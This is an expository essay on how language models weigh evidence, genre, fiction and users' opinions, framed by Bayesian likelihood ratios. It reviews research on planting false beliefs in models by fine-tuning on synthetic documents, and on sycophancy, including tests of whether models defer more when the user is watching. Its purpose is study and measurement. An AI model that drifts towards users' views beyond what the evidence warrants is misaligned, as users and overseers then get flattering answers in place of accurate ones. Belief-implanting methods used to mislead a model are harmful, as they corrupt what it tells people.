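A second report rarely matches the first word for word. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six models evidence that contradicted their memorized answers, such as a sentence with the wrong number of episodes in a television series. They then added either exact copies or paraphrases of the sentence. The table shows how often three of the models accepted the new claim on a set of common factual questions.

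| Evidence in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 75% | 48% | 56% |
| The same sentence three times | 73% | 81% | 88% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 87% | 87% | 93% |

Exact copies had little effect on ChatGPT, the oldest of the three models, but a large effect on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Paraphrases had a larger effect than exact copies on all three.

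If one person wrote all three sentences, the paraphrases add no more evidence than the copies. But the prompts did not name a source, and different wording is some sign that a second person is reporting independently. A reader could therefore reasonably lower the probability of copying and give the paraphrase a likelihood ratio above 1. To test whether the models' response was reasonable in this sense, an experimenter could tell them that one person wrote every version. Any advantage the paraphrases still had over a single sentence would then be hard to justify, unless the new wording had cleared up a misunderstanding.

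Reports can depend on each other even when they share no sentences. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gives the example of three AI agents that share a model family, a search corpus or an upstream tool, and so provide much less independent information than three unrelated sources would. Most of the models in that study were sensitive to at least some dependence between sources. They were also more likely to adopt a source's mistake when it matched an answer they already found plausible than when equally frequent mistakes pointed to other answers.

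Both findings apply when one model consults another from the same family. The two models may have learned the same error from similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence, but the first model also adopts this kind of error most readily. Comparing the wording of the two answers would not reveal the problem. To discount the second answer correctly, the model needs to know where each answer came from, which is often missing from the prompt.

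## What stories, fiction and genre do to belief

When a prompt gives no source for a claim, the genre of the text can still help a reader judge how far to trust the claim. Someone who writes in a trial report that 80 of 100 patients recovered is stating it as fact. A novelist who writes the same sentence is not making a claim about real patients and may have picked the number to suit the plot. The sentence can therefore warrant different likelihood ratios in the report and the novel.

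### When genre is evidence

Take the short story in which a doctor reads the trial results to her sister over dinner. Suppose the writer copied the figures from a real trial with probability *t* and otherwise made them up, and that made-up results are favourable half the time whether or not the drug works. The probability of a favourable result in the story is then

if the drug works: 0.8*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*)

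if it does not: 0.2*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*).

| Chance that the figures are real (*t*) | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.30 |

A reader who treats every story as a report always moves to 0.63, which is 28 points too high if *t* is 20%. A reader who dismisses every story stays at 0.30, which is 29 points too low if *t* is 90%.

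The right value of *t* can vary within a single book. A thriller set in Paris will probably put the Louvre on the correct bank of the Seine, because readers would notice a mistake, but its murder is invented. A sensible reader could learn the museum's location from the thriller but wouldn't use it to estimate the city's murder rate.

In this example, genre matters only as a clue to where the figures came from. If an author's note identifies the trial and confirms the numbers, the reader no longer needs that clue, and the story should change the reader's belief as much as the report does. An experimenter could therefore test for drift by stating the source of the figures and then varying the genre. Any remaining difference in belief would need some other justification.

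### Learning from fiction

People pick up facts from fiction, including wrong ones. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, had students read short stories that contained errors about the real world and then take a general knowledge test. The students gave some of the errors as answers, and warning them beforehand that the stories might contain mistakes did not help. Having them press a key at each error they noticed reduced the effect but did not remove it. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with warnings about repeated statements.

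Some of this learning is reasonable, since the background facts in fiction are mostly right. Learning from fiction is harder to justify when the story contradicts something the reader already knew.

Stories can also change opinions about the world without stating any general claim. In *The role of transportation in the persuasiveness of public narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied "transportation", a reader's absorption in a story. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more in line with the story. When instructions on how to read the story reduced absorption, they also weakened those beliefs. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference.

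A careful reader would hardly change their beliefs whether the story was labeled fact or fiction, because one real murder is very little evidence of how common such murders are. The label's lack of effect therefore doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. But these readers' beliefs depended on how absorbed they were in the story, which has no bearing on the frequency of murder.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), a meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, found that statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes when people had little emotional stake in the issue, but anecdotes were more persuasive when the stake was high, as with severe threats or questions of health. A user who asks whether a drug works often has a high emotional stake in the answer.

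### A theft, two suspects and an urn

In most studies of narrative persuasion nobody can calculate how far the story should have moved its readers. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, solved this problem by attaching known probabilities to the clues in a detective story. A small town has suffered a series of thefts, and one of two suspects is guilty. In each of ten rounds, participants received a randomly drawn clue and stated the probability that each suspect was the thief, with payment for accuracy. They knew the odds in advance:

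- with probability 0.45 the clue names the guilty suspect;
- with probability 0.30 it names the innocent one;
- with probability 0.25 it names neither.

A clue that names a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, in favour of that suspect's guilt. If three more clues have named the first suspect than the second, the odds that the first is guilty are 1.5³ to 1, a probability of 0.77. A further clue that names neither suspect has a ratio of 1, so it should not change that probability.

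The experimenters randomly assigned 379 people to one of three versions. The first was the story. The second replaced the story with coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, where white balls gave no information. The third kept the story but replaced each uninformative clue with a message that there was no new information. The last row of the table comes from a simulation that combined perfect Bayesian updating with the resets that participants made in each version, which are described below.

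| | Story | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised after an uninformative signal | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average change after such a signal, in points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants who best fit a "reset" rule | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| Typical number of signals needed to reach 95% certainty | 74 | 61 | 42 |

The correct figure in the first two rows is zero. A pure Bayesian would typically need 40 signals to reach 95% certainty. The "reset" rule describes people who responded to informative clues in a roughly Bayesian way but went back to exactly 0.5 after an uninformative one. Someone at 0.77 who resets loses three clues' worth of evidence. The loss seems to last, because after the next informative clue, people's answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from a starting point of 0.5 and far from what it gives from their earlier belief.

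These changes did not favour either suspect, so the effect differs from the persuasion that Green and Brock studied. On the coherence view, it would produce a negative Martingale Score.

The story was also not the main cause of the resets. Participants who read the same story with "no information" messages almost never reset, while some of those who saw white balls did. When Albertazzi and colleagues compared people with equally lopsided evidence, the story produced only slightly more resets than the urn, and the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest finding is that an irrelevant detail causes more resets than an explicit statement that nothing has turned up, and the story may make this somewhat worse.

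Some participants may have chosen 0.5 as a safe answer when they felt unsure how to read the clues, since it paid the same whichever suspect was guilty. If so, their reports moved more than their beliefs did. This is a better defence of the participants than the argument that detective writers rarely include a detail for no reason. Outside the laboratory, that convention would justify looking for meaning in a sketch of the suspects. But these participants knew that the clues were random, and a search for hidden meaning would more naturally lead towards one suspect than to exactly 0.5.

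The same three versions would make a good test for a language model, since the correct answer is known at every step.

### Genre in a model's prompt

Few experiments give a model the same claims in different genres, and none seems to have compared fiction, news, an essay and a scientific paper side by side. The closest studies compare two kinds of news, or a story with a conversation.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 articles about celebrities and 379 articles of hard news, such as politics and crime. All were genuine and came from one collection. The models judged from the text alone whether each article was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the celebrity articles and 7.4% of the hard news fake. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom called either kind fake and showed no clear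 difference between the two.

Lai treats the gap as unfair to legitimate journalism, and notes that the gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. However, a model that used genre correctly could show the same gap. Suppose that 80% of hard news articles and 60% of celebrity articles are real, and that an article has some suspicious feature that is three times as common in fakes. The odds that the article is real fall from 4:1 to 4:3 (57%) if it is hard news, and from 3:2 to 3:6 (33%) if it is about a celebrity, so the reader should accept the first and reject the second. The reader will then wrongly reject a larger share of genuine celebrity articles than of genuine hard news. To show that a model is too suspicious of a genre, an experimenter needs to know how often articles in that genre are false and whether the model's credences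 match that rate.

The models' explanations are still somewhat concerning. Among the explanations for 85 celebrity articles that the models wrongly rejected, about a third treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and a quarter expressed distrust of entertainment journalism in general. Being unable to check a claim is a reason to stay near one's prior, not to judge the claim fake.

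Lai also had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity articles in the style of hard news. DeepSeek's rate of "fake" verdicts stayed at 10%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. That rise is too small to mean much, since it reflects seven articles that changed to "fake" and two that changed to "real". But there was no sign that the more sober style made the articles more believable, so the "fake" verdicts probably had more to do with the subject matter than the prose.

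Changing the model's role had a larger effect. When the prompt described DeepSeek as a fact-checker for entertainment news, it reversed 77 of 155 wrong verdicts and caught fake celebrity articles about as often as before. The role contains no information about any particular article, so on the Bayesian view it should not matter. On the reasoning view, it might help by leading the model to use knowledge it already had. Part of the improvement may be chance, because repeating the original prompt had changed 94 of 249 verdicts.

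Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a story and of conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a simple classifier to tell factual from non-factual answers using the internal activity of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They then replayed ready-made conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the classifier rated non-factual answers on those topics as *more* factual than the factual ones. Its ratings of answers about basic science hardly changed. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

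This result is consistent with the model giving fiction less weight, but the comparison changes more than the genre. In the replayed conversations, the strange claims appear as the model's own earlier replies. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role set up by the conversation, and a story about someone else gives it less of a role to play. The classifier may therefore be tracking which answers fit the role. The researchers partly guarded against this by including training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, so the classifier could not rely only on which reply the prompt called for.

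### Genre in training documents

Developers train language models on novels, news and scientific papers, so genre could also affect which claims a model learns in training. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in models by fine-tuning them on invented documents, and tested which features of the documents mattered.

The original documents contradicted one another, mentioned the false fact only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Claude then produced several revisions of the set, each focused on one kind of flaw. Making the documents consistent and restating the false claim directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

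The belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. This contrasts with the source preferences that Schuster and colleagues found in prompts. One possible reason is the number of documents. If each of 40,000 documents counted as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, together they would multiply the odds by a number with more than 170 digits, which would make any difference in credibility negligible. A model could avoid this by discounting the documents for their common origin, but nothing in the results suggests that this one did.

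Replacing technical terms with lay language weakened the belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between a true and a false account of the topic, both written in highly technical language. The model may have treated plain prose as less reliable, or it may have been less able to connect the technical account with what it had learned. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

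With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to apply the false fact in related tasks. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with invented events written up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Models trained on these documents did better on multiple-choice questions about the events than models trained on structured lists of the same facts. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference.

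There were only about 66 lists, which put them at a disadvantage because the models saw each one many more times and soon memorised it. Accuracy also rose on questions about events the models had never read about, so they had partly learned what the invented answers tended to look like. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment shows that the form of a document can affect how well a model learns a fact. It cannot show whether models discount fiction, because the documents did not present the events as fictional.

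### Training on documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues also tried adding a notice to the top of every document to explain that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version, they also listed which parts were untrue. In a third, they described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

These notices weakened the model's belief only in claims that flatly contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model understood the notices, since it readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

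If a person read 40,000 documents saying that Roman concrete absorbs methane, each with a notice that the claim was false, and came away believing it, we would say their reasoning had failed badly. The notices remove any reason to treat the documents as evidence, so by the standard of conditionalization the change is drift. But fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable, which does not require the model to weigh evidence. The claim about methane helps predict the rest of a document whether or not the first line denies it.

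The researchers did prevent the false belief by replacing the documents with example conversations. In these, the system prompt, a set of instructions at the start, gave the false facts, labelled them as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without the system prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model behaves when it is pretending and left its ordinary answers alone. The same instruction at the top of a document stopped the model from adopting the most absurd claims but only weakened its belief in others.

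A novel also invites its readers to pretend, so a model might treat recognisable fiction differently from a document with a bare denial. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan describes informal fine-tuning experiments on this. The sentence "The document below is false" had little effect, but attributing the document to a known fiction author significantly reduced the model's belief in its claims, as did a credible expert's statement that the claims were false. The proposed explanation is that models have often seen fiction under an author's name and experts correcting mistakes, but have rarely seen a true-looking document under a one-line denial.

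This is thin evidence, and the result could depend on the particular authors and facts. A useful test would be to train one model on documents that carry a novelist's name and another on the same documents with a journalist's name. If the novelist's name keeps the model from believing the invented events but not the accurate background facts in the same text, the model has learned to treat fiction roughly as a sensible reader of the Paris thriller does.

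## When deferring to a speaker is rational

A user's remark "I think this drug works" can be evidence even without a trial or an argument, because people's opinions depend partly on the facts. If the user gets 80% of such yes-or-no questions right, they will say "it works" 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for the trial, so a model that gives the drug a 0.30 probability of working should raise that to 0.63.

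Some movement towards a user's opinion is therefore correct, and sycophancy is movement beyond what the opinion justifies. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the credence should rise to 0.39, so a model that raises it to 0.63 has moved too far.

### What an opinion is worth

Philosophers disagree about why testimony justifies belief. According to Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*, David Hume held that it does because experience has shown testimony to be mostly true, just as experience has shown that fire causes smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts this with the view that testimony is a basic source of justification, not reducible to perception, memory and inference. The likelihood ratio fits Hume's view more naturally because it depends on how often the speaker is right. A language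 model rarely has a user's track record, so it has to estimate one from clues in the conversation and from what people tend to know.

An opinion is worth less if it rests on evidence the model already has. If all the user knows about a drug comes from a trial report that is also in the prompt, counting both the report and the user's opinion mostly counts the report twice.

Some measures of sycophancy treat any response to the user's opinion as a fault. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how steeply a model's expressed credence rises with the user's. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a model to give the same answers with and without an assertion of authority. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare how often a model gives an answer after a nudge towards it and after a nudge away. Their scores generally rose as the user's wording went from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They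 regard this as social pressure because the user has added no content. But if people who say they are certain are right more often than people who say "maybe", the model has some reason to respond to the difference. These measures can show that a user's stance moved a model, but not whether it moved the model too far.

### Comparing the user with a stranger

*BASIL* tries to separate the two with a control. The researchers gave models some evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named stranger ("Emma believes..."), and with the user's own opinion ("I believe..."). The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture. A rational response to an opinion should also occur when the opinion is the stranger's, so the first metric,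 which the researchers call descriptive, measures sycophancy as the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. The table gives average shifts in log odds.

| Model | Stranger, compared with no opinion | User, compared with stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
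| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If these are natural logarithms, a shift of 0.07 takes a credence from 0.50 to 0.52, and a shift of 1.16 takes it to 0.76. The user had a statistically significant extra effect on every model, but the effect was very small on the last two.

The control assumes that the user and the stranger, Emma, are equally informative. But the user may know more about the situation, and the model gets Emma's opinion second-hand. However, the researchers note that quoting only Emma may hint that the user agrees with her, in which case the control itself includes some sycophancy. These doubts matter most when the gap between the model's responses to the two opinions is small. Llama 3.2 1B did not respond to Emma's opinion but shifted a lot in response to the user's, although the prompt gave no information about what either of them knew.

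The second metric, called normative, compares the model's answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. This posterior includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, which amounts to giving the opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. A model could therefore score worse for giving a well-informed user's opinion the right weight.

When a model's credence was already above the Bayesian answer, following the user increased its error. This was guaranteed because the analysis covered cases in which the user had pushed the credence even higher. When the credence was too low, following the user usually reduced the error. The researchers call this a "compensatory distortion", meaning that the model gets closer to the right answer for the wrong reason.

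They also tried two kinds of remedy. The first, calibration, adjusts a model's priors to match how often outcomes occur, then multiplies the odds of its posteriors by the same factor. This reduced the average squared error, but it cannot correct an excessive update. Suppose a prior of 0.30 should have been 0.70. Calibration raises the Bayesian posterior after the drug trial from 0.63 to 0.90, and a stated posterior of 0.80 to 0.96. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 5, but the stated odds are still 2.3 times too high. The shifts towards users hardly changed because the researchers measured them in log odds.

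The researchers also tested fine-tuning as a remedy, using Llama 3.2 1B. One method trained the model on its own most Bayesian answers, and the other trained it to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with the first method and to 0.41 with the second. But the first method also raised the response to strangers from about zero to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five sampled answers instead of taking one, the first method increased the total shift towards the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. The training used the same target answer whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so a model that learned it perfectly would ignore even well-informed users.

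### Changing the speaker and the audience

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users largely because they respond to claims in the prompt in general. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For each question a model had answered correctly, they added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible. They then counted how often the model switched to that answer.

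Models changed their answers more often when the user said "I believe the answer is B" than when the user said "a friend thought it was B". But they followed a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user. When the user reported that a tool had returned B, most models followed almost as often as when they had called the tool themselves. That is reasonable if users report honestly, but it also means that a user can make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to a tool.

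Shapira and colleagues also told models whether a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed more accurate sources more often, as they should. It is harder to tell whether they followed the less accurate ones too often. On a yes-or-no question, an answer from a source that is right 20% of the time is evidence against that answer. On a question with ten options, like many in MMLU-Pro, the same source does better than chance. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine options, its endorsement favours the endorsed option over any other by a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.089, or 2.25. But the endorsed option was especially tempting. If half of the source's mistakes fall on that option, the ratio is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, and the endorsement should make the model less confident in it.

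In another test, the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers. When models changed their answer, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. Each wrong answer came from the user as often as from the source, so the plausibility of the answers cannot explain this preference.

A model might still agree with users to please them. To test this, the researchers told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models had misunderstood the instructions by checking their comprehension and giving them a side task in which the better choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

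This is good evidence against deliberate flattery that depends on who is watching. It does not rule out a habit of agreement that models learned because human raters rewarded it in training, since such a habit could persist when the user is absent.

Results from two smaller open models fit the evidence-based account less well. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which express a wish but give almost no information about the answer. Llama 3.1 8B followed such wishes 58% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 74%. For ordinary statements of belief or doubt, the figures were 57% and 51%. If these models had been responding to evidence, the wishes should have affected their answers much less than the statements of belief or doubt did.

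### When a remedy makes a model stubborn

A model can avoid sycophancy by refusing to change its answer for anyone. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from a user with how often they adopted one from a credible source. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was right and the speaker endorsed a wrong one, and on the other half, the model's first answer was wrong and the speaker endorsed the right one.

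| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 hardly distinguished between the two kinds of speaker. Its gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, although it looks much better than Sonnet 5 on the first column alone. It also often rejected credible corrections of its mistakes. Opus 5 may simply be less likely to change its first answers. That would be sensible for a model that is nearly always right, but it is a disadvantage on questions the model got wrong, which made up half of this test.

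Comparing different settings of the same model removes the difference in firmness between models. The researchers added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and in the open models they also altered the internal activity. Models then followed both users and credible sources less, and the two declines were correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. A developer who looked only at the sycophancy score would count this as progress, even though the model had also become harder to correct.

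To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed a small number of weights from the two open models:

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model had given in to an unsupported user.
2. They estimated how much less likely those replies would become if each weight were zero.
3. They set aside the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
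4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions.

None of the examples involved a credible source. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave in to users 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen 29%, down from 51%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log odds towards the answer it supported.

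| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the removal reduced the user's harmful influence by 35% and the source's useful influence by 53%, so it weakened good corrections more than bad ones. The result was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%. Both models kept most of their other abilities, including learning the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the removal did not damage their use of context in general.

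The researchers then selected weights again, using only examples with reliable sources. This recovered 39% of the original weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen, compared with about 1% for a control based on recalling facts. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70%. The mechanisms therefore overlap but are not identical, so a more selective remedy may be possible. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar overlap and only modest gains from trying to separate the two behaviours.

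The trade-off may be weaker when models have room to reason. Shapira and colleagues' behavioural prompts all asked only for the letter of an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model cannot finish reasoning, but that with enough room they behave separately and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

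Being able to check a claim also reduces the need to trust the speaker. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve, and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they could solve. The two models tested at maximum reasoning never conceded on the reasoning questions. Some deference on an unsolved puzzle is reasonable, since a model with no firm answer of its own should give more weight to someone else's.

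Bhalla and Gligorić's remedy has the model reason through what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and if it ignored the suggestion. For Claude Opus 4.6 and users who sounded certain, this cut the sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02, and they report that the method does not suppress responses to genuine evidence. But it made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with users, disagree even more. A model that reliably shifts away from users' opinions is also failing to treat them as evidence, unless those users are usually wrong.

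### "Someone said that"

The way a claim is reported, as well as who made it, can indicate how far to trust it. Jhang's models usually moved less when "someone said" something than when they had "learned" it. In 13 of 15 set-ups, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less, a reduction of about 11% to 37%.

Under simple assumptions, these percentages indicate how far the models trusted the anonymous speaker. Suppose a model is certain of what it has "learned" and would barely change its original credence if it found out that the sentence was false. Then a report it considers 80% likely to be true should produce 80% of the full movement. By this reasoning, the models considered the reports roughly 63% to 89% likely to be true. Nobody has measured how often such remarks are true, so we can't tell whether the models trusted the speaker too much or too little. The right size for the full movement is also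 unknown.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the models applied one consistent discount. A fixed level of trust in the speaker would have reduced the effects of strengthening and weakening sentences by about the same proportion. For OLMo 2, the reported wording cut the effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7, while weakening sentences lowered its credence by about 26 points with either wording. For GPT-6.1 Sol, weakening sentences lost more of their effect than strengthening ones. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, so they need a separate test.

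Discounting a claim can reduce its effect to zero but cannot reverse it, yet the share of sentences that moved OLMo 2 in the wrong direction rose from 16% to 22% with the reported wording. Some of this increase may be noise. When Jhang asked OLMo 2 the same question twice, its answers differed by about 8 points on average, and noise of that size reverses a small movement more easily than a large one.

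Other reversals look too large to be noise. One scene showed two college football players, and the added sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. A Gemma 4 model's credence in the conclusion fell from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but rose to 100% when "someone said" it. Dismissing the remark as absurd would justify staying at 80%, but not becoming certain. Jhang suggests that people sometimes say "someone said" to signal doubt, which could justify treating a report as evidence against the claim, but the signal would have to be strong to justify a rise of 20 points.

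### Support at the time, or truth in the end

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 that the answer to a question is "yes", and a user who is right 80% of the time says "yes". The model should raise its credence to 0.73 and change its answer. In 100 such conversations, the new answer will be right about 73 times. A benchmark made up only of the other 27 conversations would score this model as completely sycophantic, although it gave the user's answer the right weight.

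Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model made it. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported guess is sometimes right, but the model cannot know this in advance. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies changes by outcome, counting those from right to wrong as sycophantic and those from wrong to right as corrective. Sycophantic changes outnumbered corrective ones in all six models, which the paper takes as evidence that the models were not correcting themselves. But the proportions also depend on how often the speakers in the test are wrong. A model that believed everyone would produce mostly corrective changes if the speakers were mostly right.

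A single update is better judged by the support available at the time than by whether it turned out to be right, because otherwise a model could get credit for following a lucky guess. The most direct way to find out how much support an opinion provides is to check how often similar speakers have been right. Outcomes over many cases can then set the weight a model should give each kind of speaker, but only if the speakers in the sample are right about as often as those the model will meet in use. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison of users and credible sources, both were right on half of the questions by design. A model that always followed the credible source would have done no better than one that ignored everybody, so accuracy on those questions could not show which model weighed speakers well.

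*Room to Reconsider* recommends reporting both how often models correct wrong answers under pushback and how often they abandon right ones, and checking the break-even error rate before calling pushback harmful. For example, if pushback makes a model correct half of its wrong answers and abandon a tenth of its right ones, accuracy improves whenever more than one in six of its first answers were wrong.

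*BASIL* also covers moral questions, which have no agreed answers to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describe a dispute between pessimists, who see something wrong with relying on other people's word in moral matters, and optimists, who think moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. A strict pessimist could consider any shift towards a user's moral opinion excessive, while an optimist would first ask how good the user's moral judgment is.

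## Finding the cause of a shift by removing and crossing parts of the input

A real prompt often mixes a trial report with a vivid story and a user's opinion. If a model's credence in the drug rises after it reads all three, the final number does not show which of them was responsible. To say that the story caused part of the rise is to say that the credence would have ended up lower without it. Nobody can check such a claim about a person, who cannot unread a story. With a language model, an experimenter can delete the story, run the same weights on the rest of the prompt and see what credence comes out. (Shapira and colleagues did the equivalent inside the model when they removed weights.)

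An experiment that deletes text needs a control, because almost any edit can change an answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers were much less stable. Even made-up words of random characters could change predictions markedly. An experimenter who deletes a story should therefore also try replacing it with neutral text of the same length.

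### Dividing a shift between evidence and style

Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of a prompt about the drug, with and without the trial result, in plain and in vivid prose. The model's credences are:

| | Plain style | Vivid style |
|---|---|---|
| No trial result | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trial result | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The trial result raises the credence by 0.25 in plain prose and by 0.28 in vivid prose, an average of 0.265. Vivid prose raises it by 0.12 without the trial result and by 0.15 with it, an average of 0.135. The two averages add up to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

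The shares of the parts always add up to the full shift. Adding the evidence to the plain prompt first gives a rise of 0.25, and then adding the style gives another 0.15. Adding the style first gives 0.12, and then adding the evidence gives 0.28. Both orders total 0.40, so averaging each part's rise across the two orders gives shares that also total 0.40. This is the Shapley division, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. It works for any number of parts, but the number of versions to test doubles with each added part. Twenty parts need more than a million versions, so in practice researchers test a sample.

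The trial result adds 0.03 more in vivid prose than in plain prose. This difference is the interaction, and the Shapley division, by convention, gives half of it to each part. This equal split can hide how the parts combine. If the credence were 0.30 in three of the versions and 0.70 in the version with both parts, each part would be credited with 0.20, even though neither changes the credence alone and removing either one undoes the entire shift. It is therefore safer to report all four credences.

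The shares also don't show whether the shift was justified. If the trial warrants a credence of 0.63, the model responded too weakly to it in plain prose, and vivid prose then moved its credence 7 points too far. A slightly less vivid style might have left the model at exactly 0.63, but only because the two errors cancelled out.

### Probabilities or log odds

The same calculation can use log odds. In natural logarithms, the credences 0.30, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.70 become −0.847, −0.323, 0.201 and 0.847.

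| | Effect alone | Effect with the other part present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 1.048 | 1.170 | 1.109 |
| Vivid style | 0.524 | 0.647 | 0.586 |

The averages again add up to the total, 1.695, and the trial's share is 65%, compared with 66% in probabilities. The interaction is 0.122, so the trial multiplies the odds by 2.9 in plain prose and by 3.2 in vivid prose. On both scales, the model gives the trial slightly more weight when the prose is vivid.

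The two scales can also disagree. Suppose a model starts at 0.80, the evidence always triples the odds and vivid style always doubles them. The credence is 0.92 with the evidence alone, 0.89 with the style alone and 0.96 with both. There is no interaction in log odds. In probabilities, the evidence adds 12 points in plain prose but only 7 in vivid prose, which makes it look as if vividness led the model to neglect the evidence. The difference arises only because probabilities can't exceed 1, so log odds are the better scale for testing whether style changes the weight of evidence. Probabilities are more useful for measuring how far a user was misled.

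### Reading 80,000 words of politics

Geng and colleagues used much longer inputs to look for the cause of a shift. They asked models a set of questions, gave them one of four tasks, and then asked the same questions again.

- In a debate, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question.
- In persuasion, one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds, using facts, values, norms, empathy or endorsements from admired people.
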